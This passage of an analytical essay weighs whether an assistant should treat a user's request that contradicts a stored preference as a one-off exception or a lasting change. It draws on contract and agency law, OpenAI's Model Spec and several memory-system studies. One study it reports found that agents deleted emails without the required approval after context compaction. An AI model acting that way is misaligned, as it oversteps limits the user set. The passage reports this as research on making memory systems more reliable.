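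Reliance also plays a different role with an assistant. In the plates example, the seller's booking with the slower carrier could prevent the restaurant from going back to the 1st. An assistant has no such interest to protect, and the plans at stake are usually the user's own, so reliance is a reason to inform the user, who still makes the decision. Suppose the user relaxes the rule about meat for a week, the assistant orders groceries, and on Wednesday the user writes "No more meat, please". The assistant should stop suggesting meat immediately, but it should also mention that two chickens are arriving on Thursday and that the user has promised one of them to guests on Saturday.

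A waiver also requires a person to give up a right knowingly. A user who has forgotten the entry about meat can't knowingly set it aside, so a bare request for roast chicken might not count as a waiver. It isn't a modification either, since the user hasn't thought about changing the rule. Contract law is therefore little help to the assistant in this case. The user still wants the recipe, and a short remark that the profile excludes meat would let them decide what to do about the entry.

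Courts also have much better evidence than an assistant does. The Lords in *Hughes* had both sides' letters and knew how the negotiation had ended, while an assistant may have to interpret a single sentence before anything else has happened. Courts have ways of resolving doubtful cases, including a tendency to prefer waiver to modification, but they developed them for disputes between two parties. An assistant has the advantage of being able to ask the person who wrote the rule.

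### Whether agency law fits better

Agency law deals with people who act for others. When an auctioneer sells a client's goods, the client is the principal and the auctioneer is the agent. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), taken from an influential summary of US agency law, defines an agent as someone who agrees to act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. The agent must follow the principal's lawful instructions, and the principal can withdraw the agent's authority at any time by telling the agent. Agency resembles the relationship between user and assistant more closely than a contract of sale does, because the principal can change the instructions without the agent's agreement.

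In *Defining agency and its scope*, DeMott (2015), who drafted the Restatement, describes an agent as an extension of the principal. DeMott explains that the principal can give new instructions throughout the relationship, and the agent must interpret them in light of the principal's present wishes.

Section 2.02 of the Restatement, which Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025) quotes in full, sets out how an agent should do this. An agent may do what the principal's words or conduct state or imply, and whatever is necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them "when the agent determines how to act". If the agent knows what the principal means by an instruction, that meaning applies. Otherwise, the agent should read the instruction as a reasonable person in the same position would, given the context.

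An assistant could apply this test separately at each dinner. When the user asks for roast chicken, the latest instruction is clear and the assistant should provide a recipe. When the user asks for dinner ideas a week later, the assistant has to decide again, based on the entry, the chicken request and anything the user has said since. If the user has previously explained that such requests only ever apply to one evening, the assistant should treat the chicken request as a one-time exception, even if another user would have meant it as a lasting change.

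The words "necessary or incidental" also help with Lewis's problem of what a permission covers. In one of the casebook's examples, an agent who has to drive a package across the country may buy petrol for the trip but may not sell a house. In another, an agent hired to buy first editions of gaming books may sign a purchase agreement, but not one with a clause that sends unrelated claims about childhood bullying to arbitration. These examples support the earlier suggestion that, by default, a request for roast chicken permits only what the recipe needs.

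This reasoning also applies to whether the assistant may edit the profile. Providing a chicken recipe doesn't require deleting the entry about meat, so a request for the recipe alone arguably doesn't authorize the deletion. If the entry were out of date, the assistant could argue for correcting it as part of the user's wider objective of getting suitable suggestions, but one request for chicken doesn't establish that the entry is out of date.

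Another of the Restatement's rules resembles the difference between a one-time exception and a standing one. Agents owe their principals loyalty, so an agent normally can't, for example, take a payment from the other side in a deal. The principal can consent to this after the agent discloses the relevant facts, but only for a specific act or for a specified type of act that could reasonably be expected to occur. The rule is about conflicts of interest and doesn't apply to recipes, but by analogy "chicken tonight" is permission for a specific act and "chicken at Sunday lunch" is permission for a type of act.

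Agency law has its own limits as a model. The Restatement defines an agent as a person who consents to the role and owes duties of loyalty, and software doesn't fit that definition. Much of agency law also concerns how an agent's actions bind the principal to outsiders, which is irrelevant to a recipe but could matter for a grocery order. DeMott notes that a principal's earlier consent can bind them to a transaction they no longer want. A user who gives up meat on Wednesday might still have to pay the shop for the chickens ordered for Thursday.

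More importantly, the rule "follow the latest instruction as reasonably understood" doesn't determine how long that instruction lasts. Under agency law, the user has the final say and the assistant must interpret their words in context, but a reasonable agent could still be unsure whether "Give me a roast chicken recipe" applied only to one dinner.

Agency law is least helpful to users who want to bind themselves. Suppose the entry had read "never suggest meat dishes, even if I ask for them". A principal can generally withdraw an agent's authority despite any earlier agreement between them, and the agent must follow the principal's present wishes. An assistant that followed this model would therefore provide the chicken recipe, even though the user wrote the entry for this situation.

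## The view that the latest instruction replaces the earlier one

On this view, the request for roast chicken applies to tonight's dinner and also changes the profile. The user once ruled out meat but has now asked for it, so the assistant may suggest chicken from then on. It doesn't have to judge how long the request should last, because every request lasts until the user makes a different one.

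### Why the newest statement might deserve priority

The profile belongs to the user, who can rewrite it at any time without giving a reason, much as a principal in agency law can change an agent's instructions. The entry about meat has authority only because the user wrote it, and the user also wrote the more recent request for chicken. An assistant that follows the older entry gives what the user chose on a settings page last year priority over what the user is asking for now.

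Entries also go out of date, and users rarely think to correct them. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) followed 160 people for 13 weeks to find out how often preferences change. Participants described something new they planned to do in the next two weeks, rated six of their preferences that it might affect, and rated the same six again at the next survey. Of the 470 events that had happened or were under way, 17.5% were followed by a shift of at least three points on a seven-point scale in two to five of those preferences. The participants had picked preferences they expected to be affected, and two weeks is too short to show whether a shift lasted. Still, a year is long enough for an unedited profile to become wrong.

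Going back to the old setting can also mean second-guessing the user. Suppose the user has started eating poultry and asks for a poultry recipe without explaining the change, as most people would. If the assistant goes back to suggesting lentils the following week, the user has to explain that their ethical views have changed before it will suggest poultry again. Because the entry gives a moral reason, the assistant will seem to be holding them to it.

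A defender can add that the rule is easy to learn. A user who knows that their latest instruction replaces the earlier one can predict what the assistant will do. Prediction is harder if the assistant weighs verb forms and plurals.

### Superseded instructions in OpenAI's Model Spec

The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, ranks instructions by their source. OpenAI's own rules come first, followed by instructions from developers, who build products on the models, and then instructions from users. To work out which instructions apply, the model must gather all the candidates, then drop any that conflict with a higher-ranking instruction or that a later message of the same rank has superseded. A later instruction supersedes an earlier one by contradicting it, overriding it or making it irrelevant, for instance by changing the context.

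If the profile ranks as a user instruction, the request for chicken supersedes the entry tonight. The definition is less clear about the next dinner. If the user asks "And what should I cook tomorrow?" in the same conversation, the chicken request still comes later than the entry and still contradicts it, so on a literal reading the entry remains superseded. But the request concerned one recipe, which the user now has, so it is arguably irrelevant to tomorrow's dinner. OpenAI adds that when a model can't tell a follow-up question from a change of subject, it should lean towards treating the earlier context as still relevant, and consider cues such as the time between messages. That doesn't settle the matter, since the entry and the chicken request are both earlier context. In a new conversation, the request would normally be absent and the entry would apply again, unless a memory feature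 had recorded the request.

The definition therefore covers which instruction governs a response, but doesn't distinguish between instructions the user has suspended temporarily and those the user has cancelled permanently. Two details favour the weaker reading, that the earlier instruction is only suspended. The model is supposed to ignore instructions that don't apply, which is different from deleting them. OpenAI's example of an implicit override is a user who asks the model to speak like a realistic pirate, which lifts the default against swearing. Presumably the default returns when the pirate talk ends.

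*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, summarizes the order of priority within a rank as explicit instructions over implicit ones, then later instructions over earlier ones. Recency therefore matters only between equally explicit instructions. The user has explicitly asked for chicken tonight but has at most implied that the assistant may suggest it in future, whereas the entry explicitly rules out such suggestions. Applied this way, the order would mean that the user gets chicken tonight and lentils next week.

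Like agency law, a rule of always following the latest instruction fails users who want to bind themselves. For example, someone practising French might tell the assistant to refuse to switch to English even if they beg.

### How last-write-wins storage erases a setting

Last-write-wins is a storage rule that applies this view. The software keeps one value for each topic and overwrites it when a newer value arrives. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) compares this rule with several other kinds of memory. It describes each memory as a key, which identifies the topic, and a value, which is the current claim. Two memories conflict if they have the same key and incompatible values.

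With the running example, an assistant could lose the setting as follows:

1. The user writes the entry about meat. The software stores the key "meat dishes" with the value "never suggest".
2. Weeks later the user writes "Give me a roast chicken recipe", and the assistant sends one.
3. A separate process looks through the message for preferences. It records the key "meat dishes" with the value "wants chicken".
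4. The software finds an older value under that key and replaces it.
5. The user asks what to cook for dinner. The software retrieves "wants chicken", and the assistant suggests a chicken curry.

The mistake happens in the third step, where a request for one recipe becomes a general claim about the user. After that, the storage rule works as designed. A more cautious process would have recorded nothing and left the existing entry unchanged. Adding "just this once" to the request helps only if the process detects the phrase, because a store that holds only a key and a value cannot record a duration. This mistake can cause the error that Zhao and colleagues call temporary overwrite.

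The damage also depends on how broad the key is. If the software files everything about food under "diet", the new value could erase the record of a nut allergy along with the rule about meat. If it uses a key as narrow as "roast chicken", it finds no conflict and keeps both records, so the model has to reconcile them each time the user asks about dinner.

### The TEPA experiment on reversed preferences

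Zhou and colleagues tested how different kinds of memory perform when a user's preferences reverse. They generated 50 random streams of 160 tasks each. During the phase they call full reversal, newer feedback contradicts the stored profile, and only the newer preference counts as correct. Fixed programs rather than a language model chose the answers, so that differences in the scores would come from the memory alone.

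Append-only memory keeps every record active. TEPA, the researchers' own system, archives a record once enough evidence contradicts it and retrieves only active records. For preferences, the researchers used TEPA-Full, which also validates each new record on three trial tasks before activating it. They added the same validation to last-write-wins for comparison.

| Memory | Correct during full reversal | Correct over all phases |
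|---|---|---|
| Append-only | 13.8% | 67.6% |
| Last-write-wins | Not reported | 68.6% |
| Last-write-wins with validation | 63.2% | 86.3% |
| No memory | 83.7% | 90.8% |
| TEPA-Full | 87.2% | 91.0% |

Three of these figures (67.6%, 63.2% and 90.8%) are calculated from the differences between methods that Zhou and colleagues report. They compare last-write-wins at 68.6% with no memory at 83.7%, but the first figure covers all phases and the second covers only the reversal. Over all phases, last-write-wins trails no memory by about 22 points instead of 15. The figures in the paper's abstract, including 95% for TEPA and 21% for last-write-wins, come from other tests that did not involve user preferences. In those tests, the change was in which software tool worked.

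During the reversal, append-only memory, which kept the old preferences active, did far worse than no memory at all. This supports one part of the case for following the newest instruction. But last-write-wins scored only about one point higher than append-only memory across all phases, possibly because it was slow to replace old values. In the tool tests, it stored a new value only after succeeding with it. If it worked the same way here, its low score is weak evidence of how a system would do when told the new preference directly.

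Another test, MemoryAgentBench, did supply the new information directly. Its questions are about facts that later statements update, and last-write-wins and TEPA both answered 89% of them correctly, compared with 58% for append-only memory. Last-write-wins suits information that has one current value. A new address makes the old one wrong, and "From now on I eat poultry" replaces part of the old rule. But one roast chicken doesn't show that the user has stopped avoiding meat.

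TEPA requires more evidence to revoke a record than this view does, even though it might seem to support the view. It estimates a record's reliability as (s + 1) ÷ (s + f + 2), where s is the number of observations that supported the record and f the number that contradicted it. By default, it revokes a record if this estimate falls below 0.3 after at least five observations, or if the recent success rate falls below 0.34 after at least three outcomes. A record with four supporting observations and one contradiction scores 5 ÷ 7, or about 0.71. A single request for chicken could therefore not remove the entry about meat. TEPA-Full also scored almost the same as no memory over all phases, so its benefit on this stream was that it stopped stored preferences from doing harm.

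### Two benchmarks that reward the newest preference

*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether assistants rely on stored memories when they shouldn't. One of its five tasks covers preferences that the user has since changed, and measures how often the assistant answers correctly and how often it follows the outdated preference. In one example, a user who used to dislike music theory has more recently asked to study chord progressions and song analysis. The correct answer recommends beginner's material on theory, so the newer request counts as replacing the old dislike. That seems right for a course of study, which lasts longer than cooking a recipe.

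In another case, a user had moved on from Pacific Island music to Indian classical music. An assistant recommended suitable resources on Indian music, then offered to explore parallels with the earlier interest. Xiang and colleagues present the offer as an error because the old preference had influenced the answer. If the change had been a one-time exception, keeping the old preference in mind would have been correct.

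Their results do give a reason to remove a preference once the user has really changed it. They tested Mem0, a memory system, with Qwen3-8B, a small language model. The model answered 53% of these questions correctly when Mem0 retrieved only the updated preference, but 26% when it retrieved the old one as well. The stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell from 70% to 56%. The questions in the two groups differed, so the comparison isn't controlled, but it suggests that models struggle to choose between two versions of a preference.

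Another task in the benchmark comes closer to an exception. A user who normally wants the cheapest way to travel is planning a trip with tired parents, one of whom may need to avoid walking because of knee pain. The assistant should recommend a direct or accessible route. But the test doesn't check whether the assistant goes back to recommending cheap tickets when the user next travels alone.

HorizonBench, the benchmark for which Li and colleagues collected their survey data, has 4,245 multiple-choice questions about 360 simulated users, each with six months of conversation. About 59% of the questions concern a preference that has changed. For those questions, one of the four wrong answers generally matches the old preference, so the researchers can see when a model is still following it. One simulated user, a restaurant owner, asks in September to be comforted with stories. After several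 events in her life, she comes to prefer step-by-step plans. When she asks for a confidence boost before a radio debate in December, the correct answer is a three-step plan, and a story is the outdated choice.

If a model's mistakes were spread evenly, a quarter of them would match the old preference. All 25 models in the main comparison exceeded that share, with an average of 29%. The most accurate model, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of all questions correctly. The benchmark is hard partly because the user mentions the event without stating the new preference. The latest explicit statement can then be outdated, and an assistant that followed it would be wrong because the correct answer is the newest preference.

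Neither benchmark, as its designers describe it, includes a user who departs from a preference once and then expects it to apply again. In HorizonBench, a simulated user's preferences stay constant until a life event changes them, and each change lasts until another event. A system that invented changes would fail the questions about unchanged preferences. But the histories contain no one-time exceptions, such as chicken for a single evening, so an assistant that treated every contradictory request as a lasting change would never lose a point for mistaking a one-time exception for a lasting change.

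A test made up entirely of lasting changes could greatly overstate an assistant's accuracy. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that one in five requests that contradict a setting is a lasting change. An assistant that always amended the profile would be right about the next dinner 20% of the time, but it would be right every time on such a test.

### Wanted now, but for how long?

The main objection to this view is that the latest instruction shows what the user wants now but not how long they will want it. The argument from evidence depends on the entry and the request being about the same question. The request is about what the user wants to cook tonight, while the entry is about what the assistant should suggest when the user hasn't named a dish. The entry is still the user's latest statement on that second question. In terms of keys and values, the two sentences conflict only if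 the software has stored them under the same key.

The argument from authority has a similar weakness. The same user wrote "never suggest meat dishes" and later asked for chicken, and they had authority over the profile both times. If they wanted a one-time exception, an assistant that deletes the entry second-guesses them just as much as one that keeps an entry they have abandoned. To respect the user's authority, the assistant has to find out which change they meant, and it can't determine that from the order of the messages.

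A defender can reply that a wrong guess is easy to correct. If the assistant suggests chicken curry next week, the user can write "I still don't eat meat", and that becomes the latest instruction. This is a fair point about settings such as the length of answers, where the user sees the mistake at once and loses little by it. It is less convincing when the user can't see what the assistant has deleted, and may first notice when the weekly grocery order includes chicken. A user who makes an exception once a month would also have to restate the rule once a month, and each new version might omit part of the original, such as the ethical reason. An archive like TEPA's would help here, because the software could restore the old entry in full.

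Restating a preference also works less reliably than the reply assumes. Li and colleagues gave two newer models only the conversations relevant to each of 200 questions. GPT-6 Astra answered 27% correctly and Gemini 4 Argon answered 58%. Adding one sentence in which the user explicitly stated the change raised accuracy by 22 and 11 percentage points, respectively, but GPT-6 Astra was still wrong about half the time. The questions were unusually difficult, and a plain sentence about meat may well work better.

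Defenders of a rule that treats unmarked requests as exceptions can also point out that users are able to correct mistakes. Under that rule, a user who has changed their diet can write "From now on I eat poultry". The possibility of correction favours the latest instruction only if users are more likely to notice a missing setting than an outdated one. An assistant could make a removal easier to notice by announcing it, for example with "I've removed your rule about meat. Should I keep it for other meals?", but the user would then have to make the decision that the rule was supposed to spare them.

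## The view that an unmarked request is an exception

On this view, the assistant provides the roast chicken recipe, leaves the profile unchanged and goes back to meatless suggestions at the next dinner. The user can still change the setting in conversation, but only with words that show the change is meant to last, such as "from now on I eat poultry".

### A general rule and a particular request

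The instruction "Never suggest meat dishes" covers every future suggestion, while the request "Give me a roast chicken recipe" concerns one recipe. A particular request can depart from a general rule without changing the rule for other cases, just as a teacher can let a pupil go home early on Tuesday without changing when school ends.

The point is stronger for instructions than for descriptions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents with long-term memory, distinguishes facts, which an agent uses as evidence, from preferences, which it applies as standing instructions. The entry about meat contains both. A request for chicken is evidence against "I don't eat meat", since people mostly cook what they intend to eat. But "never suggest meat dishes" is an instruction, so the request can't make it false. At most, it makes it more likely that the user would withdraw the instruction if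 asked.

Treating the request as an exception also gives the user everything they asked for, which was a recipe. They never requested a change to the profile. One of the filters in *MemBubble* similarly rejects memories that merely record a single request for help.

Users also tend to notice mistakes made under this view. If the user has in fact started eating poultry, the next list of dinners will be meatless, and the user can object. The advantage is clearest for settings that make an agent stop and ask. If the agent wrongly restores a confirmation step, the user can hardly miss the request for confirmation, but if it wrongly drops the step, it acts without asking. *Always-On Agents* describes a gradual version of this problem, in which a preference for fast checkout becomes, over many conversations, permission to buy things without confirmation. For recipes, the advantage is small or even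 reversed, because a vegetarian will notice a chicken curry on the list at least as quickly as a new poultry eater will notice that there isn't one.

### The official comment on doubtful conduct

Contract law has a rule of thumb for a similar kind of doubt. Section 2-208 of the Uniform Commercial Code covered what the parties' conduct under a contract shows about its terms. The drafters later removed it from the uniform text, but New York's code still lists it. According to the New York State Senate's *Course of Performance or Practical Construction*, the section applies to contracts that involve repeated performance. If one party performs in a certain way and the other knows about it and could object but accepts it, that conduct helps determine what the agreement means. If the conduct cannot reasonably be reconciled with the express terms, the express terms prevail.

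Suppose the restaurant from the earlier example accepts plates on the 8th in both March and April without comment. It may have excused two late deliveries, or both sides may always have understood "the 1st" to mean early in the month. When it is difficult to tell which, the drafters' third official comment, available from the Hawaii State Legislature, favors waiver whenever that reading, combined with the rules for reinstating waived rights, is needed "to preserve the flexible character of commercial contracts" and to protect the parties from surprises and similar harm.

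The comment favours waiver over the possibility that the conduct shows what the term meant all along. It doesn't mention modification, so its preference is narrower than a general one for waiver over lasting change. For a profile, the closest question is whether a request for roast chicken is an exception or shows that the user never counted poultry as meat. The comment's reasoning favours treating it as an exception.

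This reasoning applies to amendments only by analogy. A buyer can be generous about one late delivery if it knows it can insist on the original date afterwards. Similarly, users can ask for whatever they want tonight if they know the old rule will return. This argument is weaker for a profile, because the user can also restore a setting after an amendment. Preventing surprise is a better reason to treat an unmarked request as an exception, since few people expect a request for a recipe to change their settings.

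The fourth comment adds that a single occasion of conduct falls outside the section, so a court applying this rule could not use one roast chicken as evidence of what the entry means.

The preference for waiver is meant for doubtful cases, and a dispute between Shell and a paving company called Nanakuli was not one. Shell had twice protected Nanakuli from a price increase, and those were the only increases under the contract apart from the disputed one. According to the 1981 opinion published by Justia, Shell argued that it had merely waived the price term both times, and cited the comment's preference for waiver. But according to the case notes from the Hawaii State Legislature, the jury could reasonably have found that Shell's conduct was not ambiguous and showed how Shell understood the agreement.

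### Filters that keep passing wishes out of the profile

Some recent systems treat a user's wishes as temporary unless the wording shows otherwise. In *CarryOn*, the robot's planning model can save a preference during a conversation, and a background process reviews the dialogue after the robot finishes a plan. Both save only what will still be true in future sessions. The background process's prompt limits it to explicitly stated lasting preferences and clear standing instructions, such as "always cook 2 eggs from now on". The prompt excludes requests such as "I don't want meat today" and "no salt this time". When a user mentions that he takes his charger everywhere and has to leave by five today, the profile records only the charger habit.

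Wishes that are not saved to the profile still affect the current task. The planning model's prompt gives a new wish priority over the profile for that task only. So a vegetarian who asks the robot for ham should get ham, but the next time they say "make me a sandwich", the robot should go back to lettuce.

The experiments don't test that sequence, since none of the sandwich tests involved a user who wanted ham once and then their usual sandwich again. With a real robot, the planner chose the right step all 24 times when it had to remember a preference after a restart, and 20 times out of 24 after the user had revised their diet. The preferences in both conditions were lasting ones.

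When a conversation approaches the maximum length a model can process, the software may replace it with a summary, a process called compaction. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, found that these summaries often keep the task but omit the user's conditions. In one experiment, they asked an agent to suggest emails to delete but wait for approval before deleting any. The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of 100 sessions.

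To prevent this, Wang and colleagues use a small language model that reads each user message and keeps a separate list of side constraints. These are instructions about how the assistant should work, and they remain in force for the rest of the session unless the user changes them or their scope ends. The model must decide whether each candidate instruction would still apply if the user asked an unrelated question a few messages later, and it keeps only those that clearly would. The prompt also excludes one-off corrections and states that most messages contain no side constraint.

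Suppose the user gets the chicken recipe, asks for help with a tax form, and then asks what to cook on Sunday. The request for a recipe is over, but the rule about meat is still in force. The rule was irrelevant to the tax form, so "apply" has to mean "remain in force". Otherwise every rule limited to one subject would fail the test.

When a request contradicts an existing setting, discarding uncertain cases has the same effect as treating the request as an exception. If the assistant can't tell whether "Give me some good chicken recipes" is meant as a lasting change, it stores nothing and the entry about meat stays in place. But this caution can be a problem for users who are setting up a profile in conversation, because the assistant might never store a vague remark such as "I'm not big on meat" as a setting.

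In three types of conversation, the extractor kept between 90% and 95% of the constraints, while the summaries alone kept between 1% and 12%. These figures have limited relevance to unmarked requests because, by default, the researchers introduced each test constraint with "For the rest of this session", which marks its scope. The figures also don't count one-time requests that the extractor kept by mistake. The update procedure only adds constraints and skips duplicates, so it would add "From now on I eat poultry" to the list without removing the old rule.

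### How TellOnce turns a correction into a rule

TellOnce, the rule library for coding agents by Zhou and colleagues, goes further, because it also works out how a new correction affects the rules it already has. A background process handles each message from the user in three steps:

1. It reads the message by itself and looks for a correction that might be useful in later tasks. If in doubt, it treats the message as a possible correction. If it finds nothing, the rules stay as they are.
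2. It reads the recent conversation to work out what the user rejects, what they still accept and what the agent should do in future. It has to support this interpretation with exact quotations from the user's message.
3. It checks the interpretation against the user's words and the existing rules. It can then keep, revise, replace, split or add rules, or it can defer or reject the correction.

The system first decides whether an instruction should persist. It does not store "Refactor this file," which is an ordinary task, or "for this refactor only, add no dependencies," which temporarily limits the outside software the agent may use. "In this project, do not add new dependencies" becomes a rule for that project the first time the user says it.

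A rule can also have conditions. One correction in the research material reads, "You left debug files again. Clean them before stopping." The resulting rule applies only to tasks that may create such files. Exceptions stay attached to the rule they modify, as a standing exception such as chicken at Sunday lunch should.

The system also creates no active rule from feedback if it can't reliably determine what the user wants or where the instruction applies. It removes an existing requirement only if the user explicitly retracts it. If a proposed update would remove a requirement without such a retraction, the system sends the update back for revision once and discards it if it is still invalid.

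Zhou and colleagues give an example much like the chicken request. A user who has asked for concise answers later writes "be detailed this time", and the stored preference stays the same. If the user writes "from now on, be more detailed", the system updates the rule. Both messages have a scope marker. A bare "be detailed" has none, so the rule about unresolved feedback should apply, and the preference for concise answers should stay unchanged.

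Requiring an explicit retraction is less strict in ordinary conversation than it may sound, because the system can also revise a rule when the user changes its scope or exceptions. For example, "I eat poultry now" is a clear change of diet, though it doesn't mention the entry about meat or ask the assistant to remove it. The system could respond by allowing poultry and keeping the ban on other meat, which is presumably what the user wants.

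TellOnce also tries to make sure that the agent follows its rules. Where possible, it turns a rule into a check that can block an action or send a draft back for revision. A clear rule that is hard to check remains as guidance, and an ambiguous one stays inactive.

### Whether the surviving rules are followed

If the assistant treats the chicken request as an exception, the entry about meat has to work again at the next dinner. A diagnostic test by Zhou and colleagues suggests that keeping a rule in memory doesn't guarantee this. They collected 32 long transcripts of one person's work with coding agents over about two months, and identified 142 cases in which an agent's behaviour conflicted with a correction. From these they selected 19 tasks with 29 preference checks. They removed the relevant preference from each task and varied how the agent could learn about it:

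| What the agent received | Preferences followed, average of six models |
|---|---|
| No rules | 31.6% |
| Past corrections retrieved by Mem0 | 42.5% |
| Relevant rules as text | 54.0% |
| All rules as text | 55.0% |
| Relevant rules with explicit conditions and checks | 70.1% |

Even when given the relevant rules, the agents violated almost half of the preferences. Some repeated a rule in their plan and then failed to follow it. An assistant could make the same mistake with the entry about meat and put chicken on next week's list, even though the profile had never changed. The percentages reflect one user's habits, so they may not hold for others. The researchers also chose only preferences behind recurring problems, which excludes one-time wishes.

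The main experiment used three simulated users with different preferences, who corrected the agents during a set of learning tasks. The researchers then froze the stored rules and gave the agents new tasks without further corrections. The tasks came from two benchmarks. ClawArena involves multi-step work in a folder of files that changes over time, and MemoryArena involves planning group trips. The table shows the share of questions on which the agent violated at least one applicable preference, alongside the same figure for PGMem, the competing memory system that did best on this measure.

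| Model | ClawArena, PGMem | ClawArena, TellOnce | MemoryArena, PGMem | MemoryArena, TellOnce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 73.6% | 34.7% | 36.5% | 13.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.5% | 39.2% | 15.6% | 12.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.1% | 68.8% | 32.7% | 14.5% |

TellOnce had the lowest rate in all six comparisons, and its task scores stayed within about 1.6 percentage points of the best alternative. But the experiment didn't test whether TellOnce could distinguish lasting instructions from temporary ones. The researchers had already separated them, and each memory system learned only from the sentences that expressed reusable preferences. The results show that TellOnce is good at applying lasting preferences once someone has identified them.

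A smaller test did cover that judgement. It used 192 instructions, made by phrasing each of 24 recurring behaviours in eight ways. The system rejected all 48 instructions that applied only to the current task, deferred all 24 that didn't make clear when the rule should take effect, and accepted 113 of the 120 lasting instructions. Its only mistakes about what to store were therefore seven failures to save a lasting instruction, the kind of error that is acceptable under this view. The result depended partly on the model, since Claude Haiku 4.5 deferred only 18 of the 24 unclear instructions.

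The wording of each instruction determined the correct answer, so this test shows little about requests with more than one reasonable reading. It is clear when a bare request for roast chicken takes effect but not how long it lasts, and none of the three groups covers that problem.

Tests of how the system updates existing rules were smaller still. In 16 real cases, it chose the right kind of update 15 times, and in 13 it also identified the right rule to change. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they mainly tested updates in controlled cases like these rather than in long interactions where a user's preferences change repeatedly. So there is almost no evidence on how TellOnce would serve a user who gives up meat, returns to poultry and later gives it up again.

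### Users who have to repeat themselves

This caution is bad for users who meant to make a lasting change. Someone who has started eating poultry gets a chicken recipe on Monday and a list of lentil dishes on Thursday, and the same thing happens the following week. The user could end this by writing "from now on", but one who has forgotten the profile will only notice that the assistant keeps ignoring what they like.

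This is an awkward result for a system like TellOnce, which exists so that users don't have to repeat their corrections. *Always-On Agents* also warns that benchmarks tend to reward agents for following preferences more strictly, even though a preference that has lost its authority should stop affecting the agent's behavior. An assistant that always returns to the profile could score well on such a benchmark and still annoy users whose tastes have changed.

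Defenders can reply that the assistant should treat a complaint differently from a request for a dish. As noted earlier, a correction of the assistant's conduct usually concerns the future. When the lentils appear on Thursday, the user may write "Stop leaving out chicken". That message has no explicit time marker, but it is about what the assistant suggests, so the assistant should amend the profile. The comment about debug files became a lasting rule in the same way. The user then has to put up with one unwanted list and make one complaint.

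The reply is convincing for complaints of that kind, but not every correction is such a complaint. "No, chicken, not tofu" may refer only to tonight's curry, and the extractor by Wang and colleagues would probably discard it as a one-off correction. An expanded policy in *Remember, Verify, or Ask?* covers corrections to the current task that also contain a lasting fact, and gives the content priority over the phrasing. "No, chicken, my doctor has put me back on poultry" corrects one recipe and also explains why the old entry is out of date. An assistant should save the explanation even though the correction concerns a single meal.

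The reply also assumes that the user notices the mistake. Someone who always names a dish will get it and may never see a list of suggestions. Another user may see five meatless dinners, pick one and assume the assistant has no better ideas. Neither user complains, so the assistant never receives the correction it is waiting for.

A short note with the recipe, such as "I've kept your rule about meat for future suggestions", would help these users. Those who wanted chicken only once can ignore it, because the assistant has already done what they intended.

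## The view that only a deliberate edit changes the profile

On this view, nothing the user says in conversation changes the profile. The assistant still provides the roast chicken recipe, and if the user writes "from now on I eat poultry", it allows poultry for the rest of that conversation. But the entry about meat stays the same until the user edits it separately, for example on a settings page. People who treat unmarked requests as exceptions would accept "from now on" as an amendment, so the two views disagree only about requests with such a marker.

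### What a separate step adds

When a user asks for chicken, they are thinking about dinner, and the assistant has to guess whether they want it just tonight or as a rule. An edit to the profile removes that uncertainty, because the user is then thinking about the rule itself. The old wording is also on the screen, so the user can't have forgotten the entry.

Editing also forces the user to choose the entry's exact wording. Someone who rewrites it as "never suggest meat dishes, except free-range poultry" has settled points that "from now on I eat poultry" leaves open, such as whether battery-farmed birds are allowed.

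Requiring a separate step also prevents unintended changes. A memory process can save a quotation as the user's own view. It can also do this with a line from a web page, as happened in *Remembered as Brief*. If only the user's own edits counted, neither mistake could reach the profile.

Unlike agency law and the latest-instruction view, the rule offers some help to users who want to bind themselves. If the entry says "never suggest meat dishes, even if I ask for them", a hungry user can still get a chicken recipe but can't delete the entry with the same request.

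### Contracts that allow only written changes

Many contracts contain a clause that allows changes only by a signed document. American courts traditionally gave such clauses little effect, reasoning that the parties could always agree orally to cancel the whole contract, including the clause. Section 2-209(2) of the Uniform Commercial Code took the opposite approach for sales of goods. If a signed agreement allows changes only by a signed writing, the parties can't modify it any other way. The version now published by the New York State Senate also accepts an "other signed record", which presumably covers electronic documents.

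The subsection also protects customers who aren't merchants. When a merchant supplies a form that contains such a clause, the customer must sign the clause itself as well as the form.

The leading case on the subsection, *Wisconsin Knife Works v. National Metal Crafters* (Posner, 1986), concerned pieces of metal for making drill bits. The buyer sent six purchase orders in August and September 1981. Under the conditions on the back, no modification would bind the buyer unless its representative signed it. The seller missed the delivery dates in October and November, but the buyer didn't cancel. The following July the buyer placed more orders, which it later withdrew. In January 1983, when about 144,000 of more than 281,000 pieces had been delivered, it ended the contract and sued over the delays. The jury found that the parties had modified the contract and that the seller had kept to the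 modified version.

Posner, writing for the majority of a federal appeals court, held that the clause was valid and that the jury shouldn't have considered an unwritten modification. Under subsection (4), however, a failed modification "can" operate as a waiver, though the statute doesn't specify when. Posner reasoned that the clause would be almost useless if every spoken change counted as a waiver, and concluded that a failed modification operates as one only if the other party has reasonably relied on it. A seller who has spent money because of a promise is less likely to have invented it. Since the trial judge hadn't asked the jury about reliance, the court sent the case back.

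Judge Easterbrook dissented, arguing that a waiver has never required reliance and that reliance matters only under subsection (5), when a party wants to retract a waiver for future performance. In his view, the buyer had excused the delays up to January 1983 and could then insist on its rights again, so it could end the contract but not collect damages for lateness. He thought the main purpose of such clauses was to protect an agreement from "casual subsequent remarks" and invented claims of a change.

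Posner also explained why the drafters allowed these clauses. They had dropped the requirement that a contract change be supported by consideration. That requirement had made people pause before agreeing and had provided evidence of what they agreed to. A signed document could serve both purposes instead.

Evidence matters less for a profile, because a chat message is already in writing and nobody has to prove that the user sent it. But the message doesn't show whether the user stopped to think about the rule, so the case for requiring an edit depends mainly on caution.

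### *Rock Advertising* and the clause nobody remembered

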